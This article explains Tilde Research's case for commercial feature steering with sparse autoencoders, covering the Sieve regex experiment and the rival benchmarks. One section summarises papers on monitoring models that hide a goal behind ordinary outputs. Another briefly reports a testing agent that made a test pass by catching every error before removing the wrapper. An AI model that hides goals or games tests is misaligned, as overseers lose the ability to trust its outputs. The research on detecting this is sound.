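# Dhruv Pai's case for commercially applied interpretability and model steering

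## Dhruv Pai, Tilde Research and how feature steering works

Dhruv Pai is a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of Tilde Research, a California startup that works on interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs by examining its internal states and weights. He believes interpretability should be shown to work on tasks that customers have, by giving them control over a model's behaviour at the level of features. A feature is, roughly, a pattern inside the model that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as "this code uses a regular expression" (or regex, a compact formula for matching patterns in text). A company that wants code without regular expressions could find that pattern and turn it down while the model runs, which researchers call steering.

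Companies can already change what a language model does by rewriting its instructions (prompting) or training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning). Neither requires knowledge of the model's internals, so the commercial case for steering depends on finding tasks where steering works better.

### Pai and the company

Pai did academic research on safety before moving to commercial work. An undated profile at Stanford Trustworthy AI Research describes him as a sophomore in mathematics and computer science, working with Rylan Schaeffer and Andres Carranza, mainly on mechanistic interpretability (explaining a network's behaviour by its internal parts) and on how networks learn. In 2023 the three of them, with Arnuv Tandon and Sanmi Koyejo, presented two short papers at a workshop on adversarial machine learning in Honolulu. In *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring*, Carranza, Pai and colleagues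 (2023) argued that developers need to monitor a model's internal workings, because a capable model might produce ordinary-looking outputs while hiding another goal.

The companion paper, *FACADE* (Pai, Carranza and colleagues, 2023), proposed a way to do that kind of monitoring. The method would sort a network's internal states into clusters, trace which circuits (small subgraphs of the network's computation) produce each cluster, and measure how each circuit changes the clusters' shape. A circuit that behaved as a statistical outlier would be treated as a sign of an attack on the model. The paper reports no test of the full method. Most circuit research at the time began with a feature that the researcher had picked in advance, but Pai and colleagues objected that someone defending a deployed model rarely knows beforehand which feature an attacker will use. They wanted a method that finds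 the relevant structure without labels. The main tool of feature steering doesn't need labels either, but steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas Pai and colleagues had imagined repairing a model by adjusting them.

Pai also co-wrote *Bridging Associative Memory and Probabilistic Modeling* (2024) with Schaeffer and others. *Dense Associative Memory Through the Lens of Random Features* (2024) cites it. Beyond the academic papers, his public record consists of a case study called Sieve, in which Tilde used steering to keep regular expressions out of generated test code, a few published comments answering questions about such work, and the company's unsigned texts. He has no known interview or recorded talk arguing the case at length, so this account relies mainly on the case study.

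Tilde's descriptions of itself are more sweeping than anything in that record. In a job advert on ThatStartupJob's *ML Researcher* page, the company says its mission is to build "moonshot, applied interpretability solutions" and predicts that understanding models will bring large gains in throughput, performance and safety. In the company text in Built In's *Tilde*, it calls interpretability the most important problem in the world. It offers no evidence for these claims in either text.

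The basic facts about the firm come from business directories, which disagree. Simplify's *Tilde Research* dates its founding to 2024, while Startups.fm's *Tilde* has 2020 and leaves the space for founders blank. The later date fits better with Pai's career, since he was still publishing from Stanford in mid-2023. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Tilde Research News & Updates* reports an $8 million seed round led by Khosla Ventures, with Forgepoint Capital, Soma Capital, Timeless, Bain Capital Ventures and some researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic also taking part. Simplify names Khosla as a backer too but gives no total, so the $8 million figure rests on one secondhand listing. By any of these accounts the company is small: Built In counts ten employees, in Palo Alto. It has since moved into designing model architectures as well. (A Latvian language-technology company also called Tilde is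 a different firm.)

### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers for it, often thousands of them. This list is the token's activation at that layer, written x below. In the usual design, an activation depends only on the text up to that point. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the word "bar", the model cannot yet have separated the two meanings, because the words that distinguish them come later. The same limitation applies to steering a model as it writes code. The activation reflects the code so far, and the regular expression may be several tokens away.

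A single position in the list responds to many unrelated things, so each number doesn't stand for one concept. The common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents far more concepts than it has numbers, so it stores each concept as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of all the numbers, and lets the directions overlap a little. More exactly, a feature is such a direction. Jørgensen and Hansen note that researchers still dispute how far concepts lie along directions. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), from Goodfire, another interpretability company, calls the picture largely an intuition, with limited evidence outside toy models, though it counts the success of the next tool as some support.

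That tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature values:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a table of learned weights, b_enc is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from those values:

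x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. If d_i is the column for feature i, and f_i(x) is the value of that feature, the reconstruction is b_dec plus f_1(x)d_1 plus f_2(x)d_2 and so on, with most of the terms equal to zero. Training looks for the weights that make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The other term adds up the feature values, which penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, the SAE could copy activations perfectly without isolating anything, because its dictionary is wider than the activation. A large λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Some newer SAEs penalize the number of active features instead of the sum of their values.

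Goodfire trained its SAE on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, as the model processed a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Adding web text and other sources produced more varied features, many of them easy to interpret, but the team found them less suitable for changing the model's behaviour. The team guessed that features become interpretable before they become accurate enough to intervene on. If that is right, a clear label is only weak evidence that a feature can be used to steer the model.

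An SAE outputs only numbers, so its features have to be labelled afterwards. Goodfire showed the language model Claude samples of text on which a feature was active and asked what they had in common. It then tested whether a reader given the label could tell a sample that activated the feature from one that did not. This method worked in many cases but worked less well for some of the most influential features, which tend to be active on punctuation and formatting tokens. Claude would describe the punctuation mark and miss what the model being studied had stored there about the surrounding text.

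Such cases can't be checked against known answers, because nobody knows which concepts a language model actually uses. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues make this point in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) and conclude, much as Pai does, that improving on existing methods in practical tasks would be better evidence for SAEs. They tested SAEs on probing. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect a concept. To build one for regular expressions, a researcher collects activations x from code with and without them, then fits weights w and an offset b so that w·x + b is positive when they are present and negative when they are absent. Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as a large set of unlabelled linear probes. A probe needs a good labelled dataset for each concept, while an SAE needs none for training, but someone must then find the right feature in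 the dictionary and check that it means what it seems to mean.

### Three ways to steer

In steering, an SAE's encoder computes f_i(x), the strength of feature i at the current token, and its decoder supplies d_i, the direction in which to push the activations. Jørgensen and Hansen explain that the push should not use the encoder's weights because those weights may also reflect signals other than the concept itself.

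The simplest operation is constant addition, which replaces x with

x + αd_i

at every token. A positive α promotes the concept and a negative α suppresses it. The push is the same whether or not the concept is present.

Clamping sets the feature to a chosen value c, and replaces x with

x + (c − f_i(x))d_i

The formula follows from how an SAE reconstructs an activation x. The reconstruction x̂ is never perfect, so x = x̂ + ε, where ε is the part the SAE missed. Changing f_i(x) to c in the decoder's sum moves x̂ by (c − f_i(x))d_i, and adding ε back restores that part. Goodfire keeps the error term in this way, as do Jørgensen and Hansen. Leaving it out would replace the model's real activation with an imperfect copy, which could damage behaviour unrelated to the chosen feature.

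Conditional steering adds a test. It replaces x with

x + αd_i if f_i(x) > τ, and otherwise leaves x alone,

where τ is a threshold that the operator picks. Clamping to zero already behaves much like this, because c − f_i(x) is zero wherever the feature is inactive. The operations come apart when the operator wants to push harder than zero. An encoder with ReLU can never output a negative value, but Goodfire allowed negative settings as a way of blocking a feature, and a negative clamp shifts every token in the text.

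A small example with invented numbers shows the difference, though real activations are far longer. Suppose the "regular expression" feature has direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and its encoder uses the same three weights with an offset of −1. At a token where the model is about to write a regular expression, the activation is (3, 4, 1). The encoder computes 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 4, so the feature is strongly active. At an ordinary token, the activation is (1, 0, 2) and the same calculation gives −0.4, which ReLU turns into 0.

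| Operation | Regex token, before: (3, 4, 1) | Ordinary token, before: (1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant addition, α = −6 | (−0.6, −0.8, 1) | (−2.6, −4.8, 2) |
| Clamping to c = 0 | (0.6, 0.8, 1) | (1, 0, 2) |
| Clamping to c = −2 | (−0.6, −0.8, 1) | (−0.2, −1.6, 2) |
| Conditional steering, α = −6, τ = 1 | (−0.6, −0.8, 1) | (1, 0, 2) |

Constant addition, the negative clamp and conditional steering all change the regex token in the same way, but only conditional steering leaves the ordinary token unchanged. The threshold also protects tokens where the feature is faintly active, such as at 0.5 on a string that happens to contain an asterisk. The method depends on the detector, because no edit happens if the feature stays below τ when a regular expression is coming.

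Steering this way doesn't require running the whole autoencoder each time. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who discussed Tilde's case study on the Alignment Forum, describes its code as a small addition to the model's forward pass, the calculation that produces the next token. The addition computes the chosen features and shifts the activation along their decoder directions. The other features and the error term cancel out, so skipping them saves computation without changing the result.

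Steering real models is harder than the example suggests, and suppressing a behaviour is harder than promoting it. Goodfire often found "echo" features, multiple dictionary entries that are active on similar inputs. The loss function permits this because it penalises two features at half strength the same as one at full strength. Goodfire could usually promote a behaviour by changing one feature, but often had to change several to prevent it, possibly because later layers restore what the edit removed. Some features had little or no effect when changed, although they looked much like others that worked. Goodfire suspected that the model had spread those concepts over several layers, so an edit at one layer changed only part of each one.

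The operator must also choose the feature and the strength. To find candidate features, Goodfire estimated how much a small change in each one would raise the model's score for the token it had predicted, relative to the average score over all tokens. It then added up these effects across the text. To set the strength, Jørgensen and Hansen tried clamp values from 100 to 575 and picked one for each feature, because they did not expect a single value to suit them all.

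### What each method changes in the model

Prompting changes only the input. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen use, another language model writes an instruction, for instance that every answer must bring in baseball, and the instruction goes before the user's request. The added text changes the activations, and the instruction is present for every request, competing with any others in the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it alters the network that processes all later inputs, including those unrelated to the training examples. Steering leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged and edits the activations partway through the calculation. Removing the edit restores the original model. The three methods also require different kinds of access. A customer can prompt any model that accepts text, and can fine-tune one if the provider allows training and suitable examples exist.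 Steering requires access to the activations while the model runs, which means holding the weights or finding a provider that offers such controls. Goodfire was one until it deprecated its SAE demo and programming interface in a February 2026 notice.

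## The case for feature-level control: the Sieve experiment

Pai's best evidence that access to a model's activations is useful comes from Benchify, a startup whose language model kept putting regular expressions in the tests it wrote. Adam Karvonen, then an independent consultant, spotted the problem and worked on it with Tilde. In December 2024 Karvonen, Pai, Mason Wang and Ben Keigwin published the results as *Sieve: SAEs Beat Baselines on a Real-World Task*. Marks wrote that, if true, it was the first known use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice.

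### What Benchify needed

Benchify describes its product as a code review platform that writes down properties a program should have and checks the program against them. In one of its examples, a function that computes the distance between two points on the Earth must return zero when both points are the same. A test like this doesn't need a known correct answer, such as the distance from Berlin to Paris, so the language model has fewer chances to make up a wrong one. A fuzz test runs such a check on many generated inputs.

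The main risk is a false positive, a test that fails on correct code. Benchify found that the model was much more likely to avoid false positives when it used ordinary string methods instead of regular expressions, though the resulting tests covered less. Suppose a test should check that a function's output contains only lowercase letters, digits and hyphens. The expression `^[a-z0-9-]+$` requires at least one character, so the test fails if the function correctly returns an empty string for an empty input. A test that loops over the characters and checks each one would pass.

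Benchify's prompt was already long, and the model followed most of it. When the company strengthened the instruction against using regular expressions, the model started breaking other instructions, which Marks compared to whack-a-mole. Benchify also tried having a second model rewrite the answers, but dropped that too. Pai later said his team had repeated the instruction right before generation and seen no improvement, though he called this "very circumstantial evidence".

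Pai's position is strongest in a case like this, where the customer wants to change one narrow behaviour and keep everything else. That is difficult to do by adding to a prompt that is already full. Conditional steering doesn't change the prompt, so in principle it doesn't compete with the other instructions.

### How the team tested it

The experiment used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. For Gemma, the team took an SAE from Gemma Scope, a free collection that Google DeepMind trained. The example in Tilde Research's *Sieve* code repository loads an SAE for layer 8 with about 16,000 features, of which about 71 are active on an average token.

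Tilde trained its own SAEs for Llama, on layers 8, 10 and 12. According to the model card, Tilde Research's *sieve_coding*, training used one billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions and took around nine hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Renting an A100 for that long costs tens of dollars. These SAEs keep only the largest feature values for each token (64 or 512, depending on the version) and set the rest to zero. Tilde doesn't recommend them for general use because the training data is so specialised. That limitation may not matter much to a company selling control over one customer's coding model.

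The team compared four kinds of steering:

- Constant SAE steering pushes at every token.
- Conditional SAE steering comes in a per-token version and a per-input version, which, as its name suggests, makes the decision once for a whole text.
- Contrastive steering doesn't use an SAE. It takes the average activation on text with regular expressions, subtracts the average on text without them, and pushes along the difference.
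- Probe-based steering uses the weights of a linear probe for regular expressions as the direction.

The contrastive and probe methods both need labelled examples, which the researchers had to produce themselves. A separate script in the repository compares the SAE encoder, the contrastive vector and the probe as detectors. When a conditional method fails, this script helps show whether the method missed a regex or steered the model in the wrong direction.

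For each method, the team tried a range of strengths and generated 200 outputs, which took about eight hours on one GPU. The team measured how often the model used regular expressions and had a language model grade the quality of the code. They also ran the steered models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, to check whether steering had damaged their general abilities.

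MMLU is a fairly easy test for conditional steering to pass. Exam questions on history or biology rarely contain anything like a regular expression, so a good detector would not trigger and the model would answer as usual. A low score would reveal a bad detector, but a high score is only weak evidence that steering doesn't harm the code Benchify cares about. The quality of the generated tests is better evidence.

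### What Pareto dominance means here

Tilde Research summarises the result as "Pareto dominance of SAE-based methods on fine-grained control". Pareto dominance is relevant because any steering method can eliminate regular expressions if the operator pushes hard enough to make the model produce gibberish. A fair comparison therefore also has to consider how much damage each method does.

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Suppose a probe at some strength leaves regexes in 20% of outputs and gets a quality score of 60. An SAE setting with 5% and 62 dominates it, but one with 5% and 58 doesn't, because its quality is lower. A method's Pareto frontier consists of the settings that none of its other settings dominate. SAE steering dominates the probe as a method if every setting on the probe's frontier is dominated by some SAE setting.

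The repository plots the frontiers but gives no numerical results in its text. If a method leaves regexes in 10% of 200 outputs, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points. At this sample size, large gaps between methods would be convincing, but small ones could be noise.

The experiment also shows dominance only over the methods that the team included, and the repository lists no fine-tuning baseline. Fine-tuning was a natural competitor, because anyone who can steer Llama this way can also train its weights. The training data would have been easy to collect by generating many tests and removing those that contained regular expressions. The comparison with prompting rests mostly on Benchify's earlier attempts and the repeated instruction that Pai described. So the experiment is direct evidence that SAE features beat other ways of choosing a steering direction, but weaker evidence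 that a customer should choose steering over the usual tools.

### Why the SAEs might have won

Marks suggested two explanations. Good training data for a probe is hard to get, because the examples have to isolate regular expressions from whatever usually appears with them. Steering with SAE features also seemed to allow finer control, with fewer side effects than the baselines.

The point about data fits Marks's view, given in a later exchange with other researchers, that most of interpretability's value lies in overseeing parts of a model's reasoning that no available data isolates. For instance, one model might report the answer it has worked out, while another reports the answer it expects the user to believe. Labelled examples can't distinguish these models where their answers agree. One participant doubted that this problem would come up in practice for anyone willing to put serious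 effort into creating data.

Marks called the data problem with regular expressions more "tricky and annoying" than structurally difficult, and guessed that someone skilled at generating synthetic data could train probes that outperform the SAEs. Marks saw about a 30% chance that the authors had just been unlucky with their dataset.

Later work on probing supports that doubt. Kantamneni and colleagues cite Sieve as a promising result in a setting with little labelled data, but they group it with studies that each examine a single case and use baselines of varying rigour. Their own test covered 113 classification datasets, with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. For each dataset, they picked the probing method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Adding the SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any training size.

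Goodfire objects that recent evaluations have mostly used clean labels and test data close to the training data, which may understate how useful SAEs are in real settings. It cites the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues as one example, but the objection only partly fits, because they also tried wrong labels, unbalanced classes and shifted test data, and the SAEs still showed no overall advantage. However, they tested detection, while Sieve tested steering, and a direction that detects a concept well may not be a good one for steering. The most useful follow-up would be to repeat Sieve with a better probe dataset, which is one of the independent checks that Marks asked for.

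### Whether larger models need the help

The small side effects surprised Marks more than the data advantage did. SAE steering often has unintended effects, and Marks expected that a careful instruction in plain English could usually describe the desired behaviour precisely enough. On AxBench, a steering benchmark released after Sieve, SAEs did worse than simple baselines, though Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the original test underestimated SAEs. Another commenter found the Sieve result less surprising because the steering was conditional, but added that much depends on how well the encoder works as a classifier.

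Marks's explanation was that Benchify's instructions were so long and complicated that the models couldn't follow them all. If so, the advantage may be temporary. Marks guessed that larger models would follow detailed instructions well enough to make this kind of intervention unnecessary, but wondered whether resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) might be a similar problem that scale doesn't solve. The two models in Sieve have two and eight billion parameters, and the repository lists no larger model given the same prompt, so the experiment can't test that guess.

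More recent work on automated testing gives some indirect evidence. Anthropic built an agent that writes tests of general properties, much as Benchify's product does, and then reviews its own work to reduce false alarms. In one run, a test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. The agent noticed this on review and removed the wrapper, and the test then exposed a real bug. Anthropic saw this kind of review improve notably with Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Benchify wanted to avoid regexes because they led to false positives, so a model that catches its own false positives might not need the ban.

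On the other hand, the programmer Dan Luu found that coding agents told to use a particular testing technique often apply it superficially or use the new framework to write the tests they would have written anyway. This is weak evidence about regexes, because using an unfamiliar method is harder than avoiding one construct. But it suggests that better models haven't made every testing instruction easy to enforce.

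### Checking the output instead

Regular expressions are easy to spot in finished code, which allows a simpler solution than looking inside the model. Arthur Conmy, another interpretability researcher, suggested one version to Pai on 1 December, and Pai replied the next day. The system would check the output about every 100 tokens. If it found a regex, it would go back about 100 tokens, insert a code comment with an instruction not to use regex there, and let the model continue.

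Pai called this a reasonable baseline, but said that it required compute-intensive resampling and that the comment was hard to insert usefully. He also mentioned the repeated instruction that hadn't helped, and saw no principled reason why it should work much worse than Conmy's comment. But the instruction comes before the model writes anything, on every request, whereas Conmy's comment would appear only after a regex match, right where the model went wrong. His proposal therefore resembles conditional steering, with a text search as the detector and a comment as the intervention.

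Another commenter answered the objection about compute by pointing out that model servers can store the intermediate results for text they have already processed (a key-value cache), so rewinding doesn't mean recomputing everything before that point. With a cache, the model only has to rewrite roughly 100 tokens per rewind. Pai's point about placing the comment is harder to dismiss, because the comment has to leave the code valid and still change what comes next.

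Rejection sampling is even simpler. The system generates a test, searches it for regular expressions, and tries again if it finds any. Karvonen conceded that this was "a strong baseline that we hadn't considered" and expected it to perform well. Karvonen and Marks both thought the system would have to reject whole blocks of code, not single lines. By the time a model writes the line with the regex, it may already have left out the imports or variables that another solution would need.

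One commenter worked out when this gets expensive. If an output breaks each constraint with probability p, independently of the others, it satisfies all n constraints with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The average number of attempts per success is then 1/(1 − p)ⁿ:

| Failure rate per constraint | One constraint | Twenty constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 attempts | 8.2 attempts |
| 1% | 1.01 attempts | 1.2 attempts |

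Cutting the failure rate per constraint from 10% to 1% saves about a tenth of an attempt when there is one constraint, which hardly justifies training an SAE, but it saves seven attempts when there are twenty. The commenter added that catching violations early and backtracking might be even more efficient, but would require much more complex software.

Benchify's problem was closer to the one-constraint case, since its prompt worked well enough for everything except regexes. Steering against twenty behaviours would also mean twenty interventions on the same model, and their side effects could add up. Whether rejection sampling was practical for Benchify depends on how often the unsteered model used a regex. At 50%, rejection sampling needs two attempts on average, and at 90% it needs ten. Marks raised the possibility that the rate was too high for rejection sampling to work. The overall rate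 could also be misleading. If one request in ten always leads to a regex, the rate is only 10%, but resampling will never fix that request.

After this discussion, Karvonen said the team was looking for tasks at other companies, especially ones where string matching can't measure success. That is a sensible way to narrow the claim, because a detector inside the model is more valuable when software can't recognise the unwanted behaviour in the text and so can't easily reject it. But Sieve doesn't show that steering works on such tasks, since a text search could find its target.

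### No sign of deployment

Marks asked whether Benchify would put the system into production or find an unnoticed flaw. Karvonen answered that Benchify hadn't deployed it because the company was prioritising parts of its product unrelated to machine learning. The demonstration ran on Hugging Face Transformers, a library convenient for research. One commenter thought it was probably too slow for production compared with dedicated serving software such as vLLM. Another suggested working around this by adding an almost empty layer that only applies the feature edit, so that the serving software could run the model like any other.

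There is no public sign that Benchify later deployed the system. Karvonen's CV, which covers work into 2025, describes the project as "convincingly beating baseline methods" for a startup but doesn't mention production use. It does mention that a tool from an earlier job went into software delivered to a client.

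## Does steering beat prompting and fine-tuning?

The broadest argument for choosing steering over prompting and fine-tuning comes from Goodfire, not Tilde, and Pai has published no claim as broad. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, published in November 2024, argues that developers can't edit or debug a trained model. They can reword the prompt, but this soon stops helping and breaks things that used to work. Or they can collect examples for fine-tuning, but the model may learn accidental patterns from them. A prompt is an attempt to activate certain features inside the model, so Goodfire proposed changing those features directly. It called this "zero data, no-code fine-tuning" and said that changing a feature is "as easy as testing a new prompt".

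Goodfire expected steering to add finer control alongside prompting and fine-tuning, not replace them. Developers would still write careful prompts and fine-tune models to teach them new facts. Turning up a conciseness feature shortened answers by degrees. A company with ten kinds of customer could adjust a few features for each user instead of maintaining ten prompts. A customer service agent could offer bigger discounts whenever the model detected that the customer was angry.

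Goodfire observed that its customers preferred prompting to fine-tuning partly because they wanted to move quickly to newer models. This also counts against steering. A prompt usually carries over to a new model, but an SAE fits only the model and layer it was trained on, so after each move someone has to train another SAE, label its features and choose the steering strengths again. Goodfire reported no test of steering against a good prompt or a fine-tuned model.

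### The AxBench comparison

Two months later, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran such a test on Gemma-2 models with two and nine billion parameters. For each of two layers per model, it took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. Each method had to make the model work these concepts into its answers to ordinary requests. The methods that need training data used 72 answers per concept that GPT-4o mini wrote to include it, and 72 ordinary answers from Gemma for contrast. The SAE method used the feature whose label had supplied the concept, and added that feature's direction at every token.

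A language model then graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether it included the concept (C), whether it addressed the request (I) and whether it was fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a method can't do well by ignoring the concept or by repeating it in gibberish. For each steering method, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, used five requests to pick the best one for each concept, and scored it on five others.

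| Method | How it works | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction written by another model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning that learns an edit to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not run |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning through small added matrices | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained to detect and steer | 0.57 | 0.52 |
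| Contrastive steering | Difference between two average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE | Direction of one feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | Weights of a trained classifier | 0.09 | 0.10 |

These are averages over the two layers of each model. An average of 0.17 is very low, equivalent to one answer in nine scoring 1.5 and the rest scoring zero. Prompting improved by half from the smaller model to the larger one, while no steering method improved much. That fits Marks's guess that larger models will need less help from steering.

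The ranking partly agrees with Sieve, since SAE features beat the linear probe in both experiments. But contrastive steering beat SAEs on AxBench and lost to them in Sieve. Wu and colleagues mention Sieve's result as a positive exception and accept that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' failure. The automatic labels they used tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas.

Better labels alone might not have been enough. In a variant, Wu and colleagues ignored the published labels and used the training examples to find the feature that best detected each concept. Detection improved from 0.70 to 0.92 on AUROC, but steering got slightly worse. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

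### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published a second set of discouraging results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The test data included jailbreaks and datasets not used to train the detectors. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

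An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs had also lost relevant information, since a linear probe did worse on their reconstructions than on the original activations.

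The SAEs did help the team clean its data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two kinds of prompt, because only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing such flaws also helped the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understates what SAEs contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without SAEs could spot similar flaws.

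Smith and colleagues decided to do less basic SAE research, citing their own results, AxBench and other failures. They knew about Sieve but thought that such successes mostly came from "somewhat niche or contrived settings", where the concepts were simple enough for an SAE to capture easily. It is fair to call Sieve's setting niche, though a niche may be all that a small company needs, but "contrived" fits less well because the regex problem came from a real product.

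Marks objected that the team had concluded more than the experiment tested. Even a perfect SAE, with every part of the activation sorted into human concepts, might not produce classifiers that generalise better. That depends on whether classifiers in general do better when they use few concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. Neel Nanda, another member of the team, replied that they had changed direction because of several failed applications and known defects such as missing features. Nanda would have been happy with a result slightly below the probe's, but took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts.

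Marks is right that the experiment can't measure how well SAEs decompose activations, but the rest of Marks's argument should worry a company selling interpretability. Marks doesn't count a linear probe used only as a classifier as interpretability, and thinks losing to such baselines should lower hopes for the whole field as well as for SAEs.

The result matters less for steering than for monitoring, but conditional steering needs a detector. The detector and the steering direction can come from different tools. For example, a linear probe could detect when to steer, and an SAE feature could provide the direction.

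### Choosing features that affect the output

Defenders of SAEs replied that the tests had used the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes next. They first find the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most promotes. Then they boost the feature while the model continues a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest in the model's predictions. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

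(1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the same quantity for the model without the boost. The result is the feature's output score.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma was strongly active on the word "primary" but had an output score of only 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few features scored high on both measures.

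Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on the nine-billion-parameter model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Method, Gemma-2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, unfiltered rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, filtered by output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
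| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe the gain as two- to threefold, but that compares the filtered scores with the original ones. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that the rerun scored higher than the original because it used different requests or because the grading model was unstable. Filtering also removes the rejected features' concepts, which makes the average easier to raise. A customer who needs a particular behaviour can't drop it just because the SAE has no good feature for it.

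Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs that are easier for people to understand are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict, from a feature's label, which texts activate it. They then compared the SAEs' rankings on interpretability and steering using Kendall's τb, which is 1 if the more interpretable SAE of every pair also steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if there is no relationship. The result was 0.30, which means that, ignoring ties, the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

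Wang and colleagues also selected features by how much boosting each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised the average steering score on Gemma-2 9B from 0.14 to 0.29, compared with 0.26 for Arad and colleagues' method. An SAE's interpretability was almost uncorrelated with how much it gained from this selection (τb = −0.07).

These results support using SAEs for steering but weaken the argument that understanding a model is what makes it controllable. The measures that improved steering are based on a feature's effect on the next token, so an engineer could use them to choose a direction without knowing what it means. A customer would still need some description to ask for the right behaviour.

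### What happens to the promise of no data

Jørgensen and Hansen came closest to matching fine-tuning by using labels again. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each feature was active in each post and checked how well this predicted each tag. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with very low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA had done on AxBench. Removing the output-score step made little difference, so most of the improvement seems to come from matching features to tags.

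Prompting still performed best, and it also improved with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen think the comparison is somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. But that training is why a customer would try a prompt first. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful in research than in production.

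This need for labels weakens Goodfire's claim about "zero data" but doesn't defeat it, because training the SAE still requires no labels and one tagged collection can label many features at once. Arad and colleagues' output score doesn't need labelled examples. But the operator has to test the result. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths on 20 requests, which is 400 answers for each feature, all graded by a language model. Trying a new prompt on the same requests takes 20 answers.

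The training data that SAEs make unnecessary may also be cheap. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per generated example, so 144 examples for a concept cost less than one cent. Fine-tuning on the 72 positive examples scored about four times as high as the SAEs. Doing without this data matters mainly where a language model can't easily write clean examples, which was Marks's explanation for Sieve.

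The labelled methods also differ in where they start. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and looked for its best feature, but this didn't improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen started with all the features and tags and kept the best-matching pairs. The two studies also used different SAEs and layers, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that SAEs steer well towards the concepts they have captured. A company that sells steering has to start from the customer's request. For regular expressions, Tilde trained its own SAEs on code, which made a matching feature more likely.

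### Why AxBench and Sieve can both be right

On AxBench, steering had to add a concept, such as baseball, to an answer that would not normally include it, so the direction had to be good enough to produce relevant and fluent text. In Sieve, steering had to suppress the use of regular expressions and leave the model to write the rest of the code as usual. The feature didn't have to encode which string methods should replace regular expressions.

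AxBench was also a much easier test of prompting, because the model received only one short request and one extra instruction. In Sieve, the ban on regular expressions was one of many instructions.

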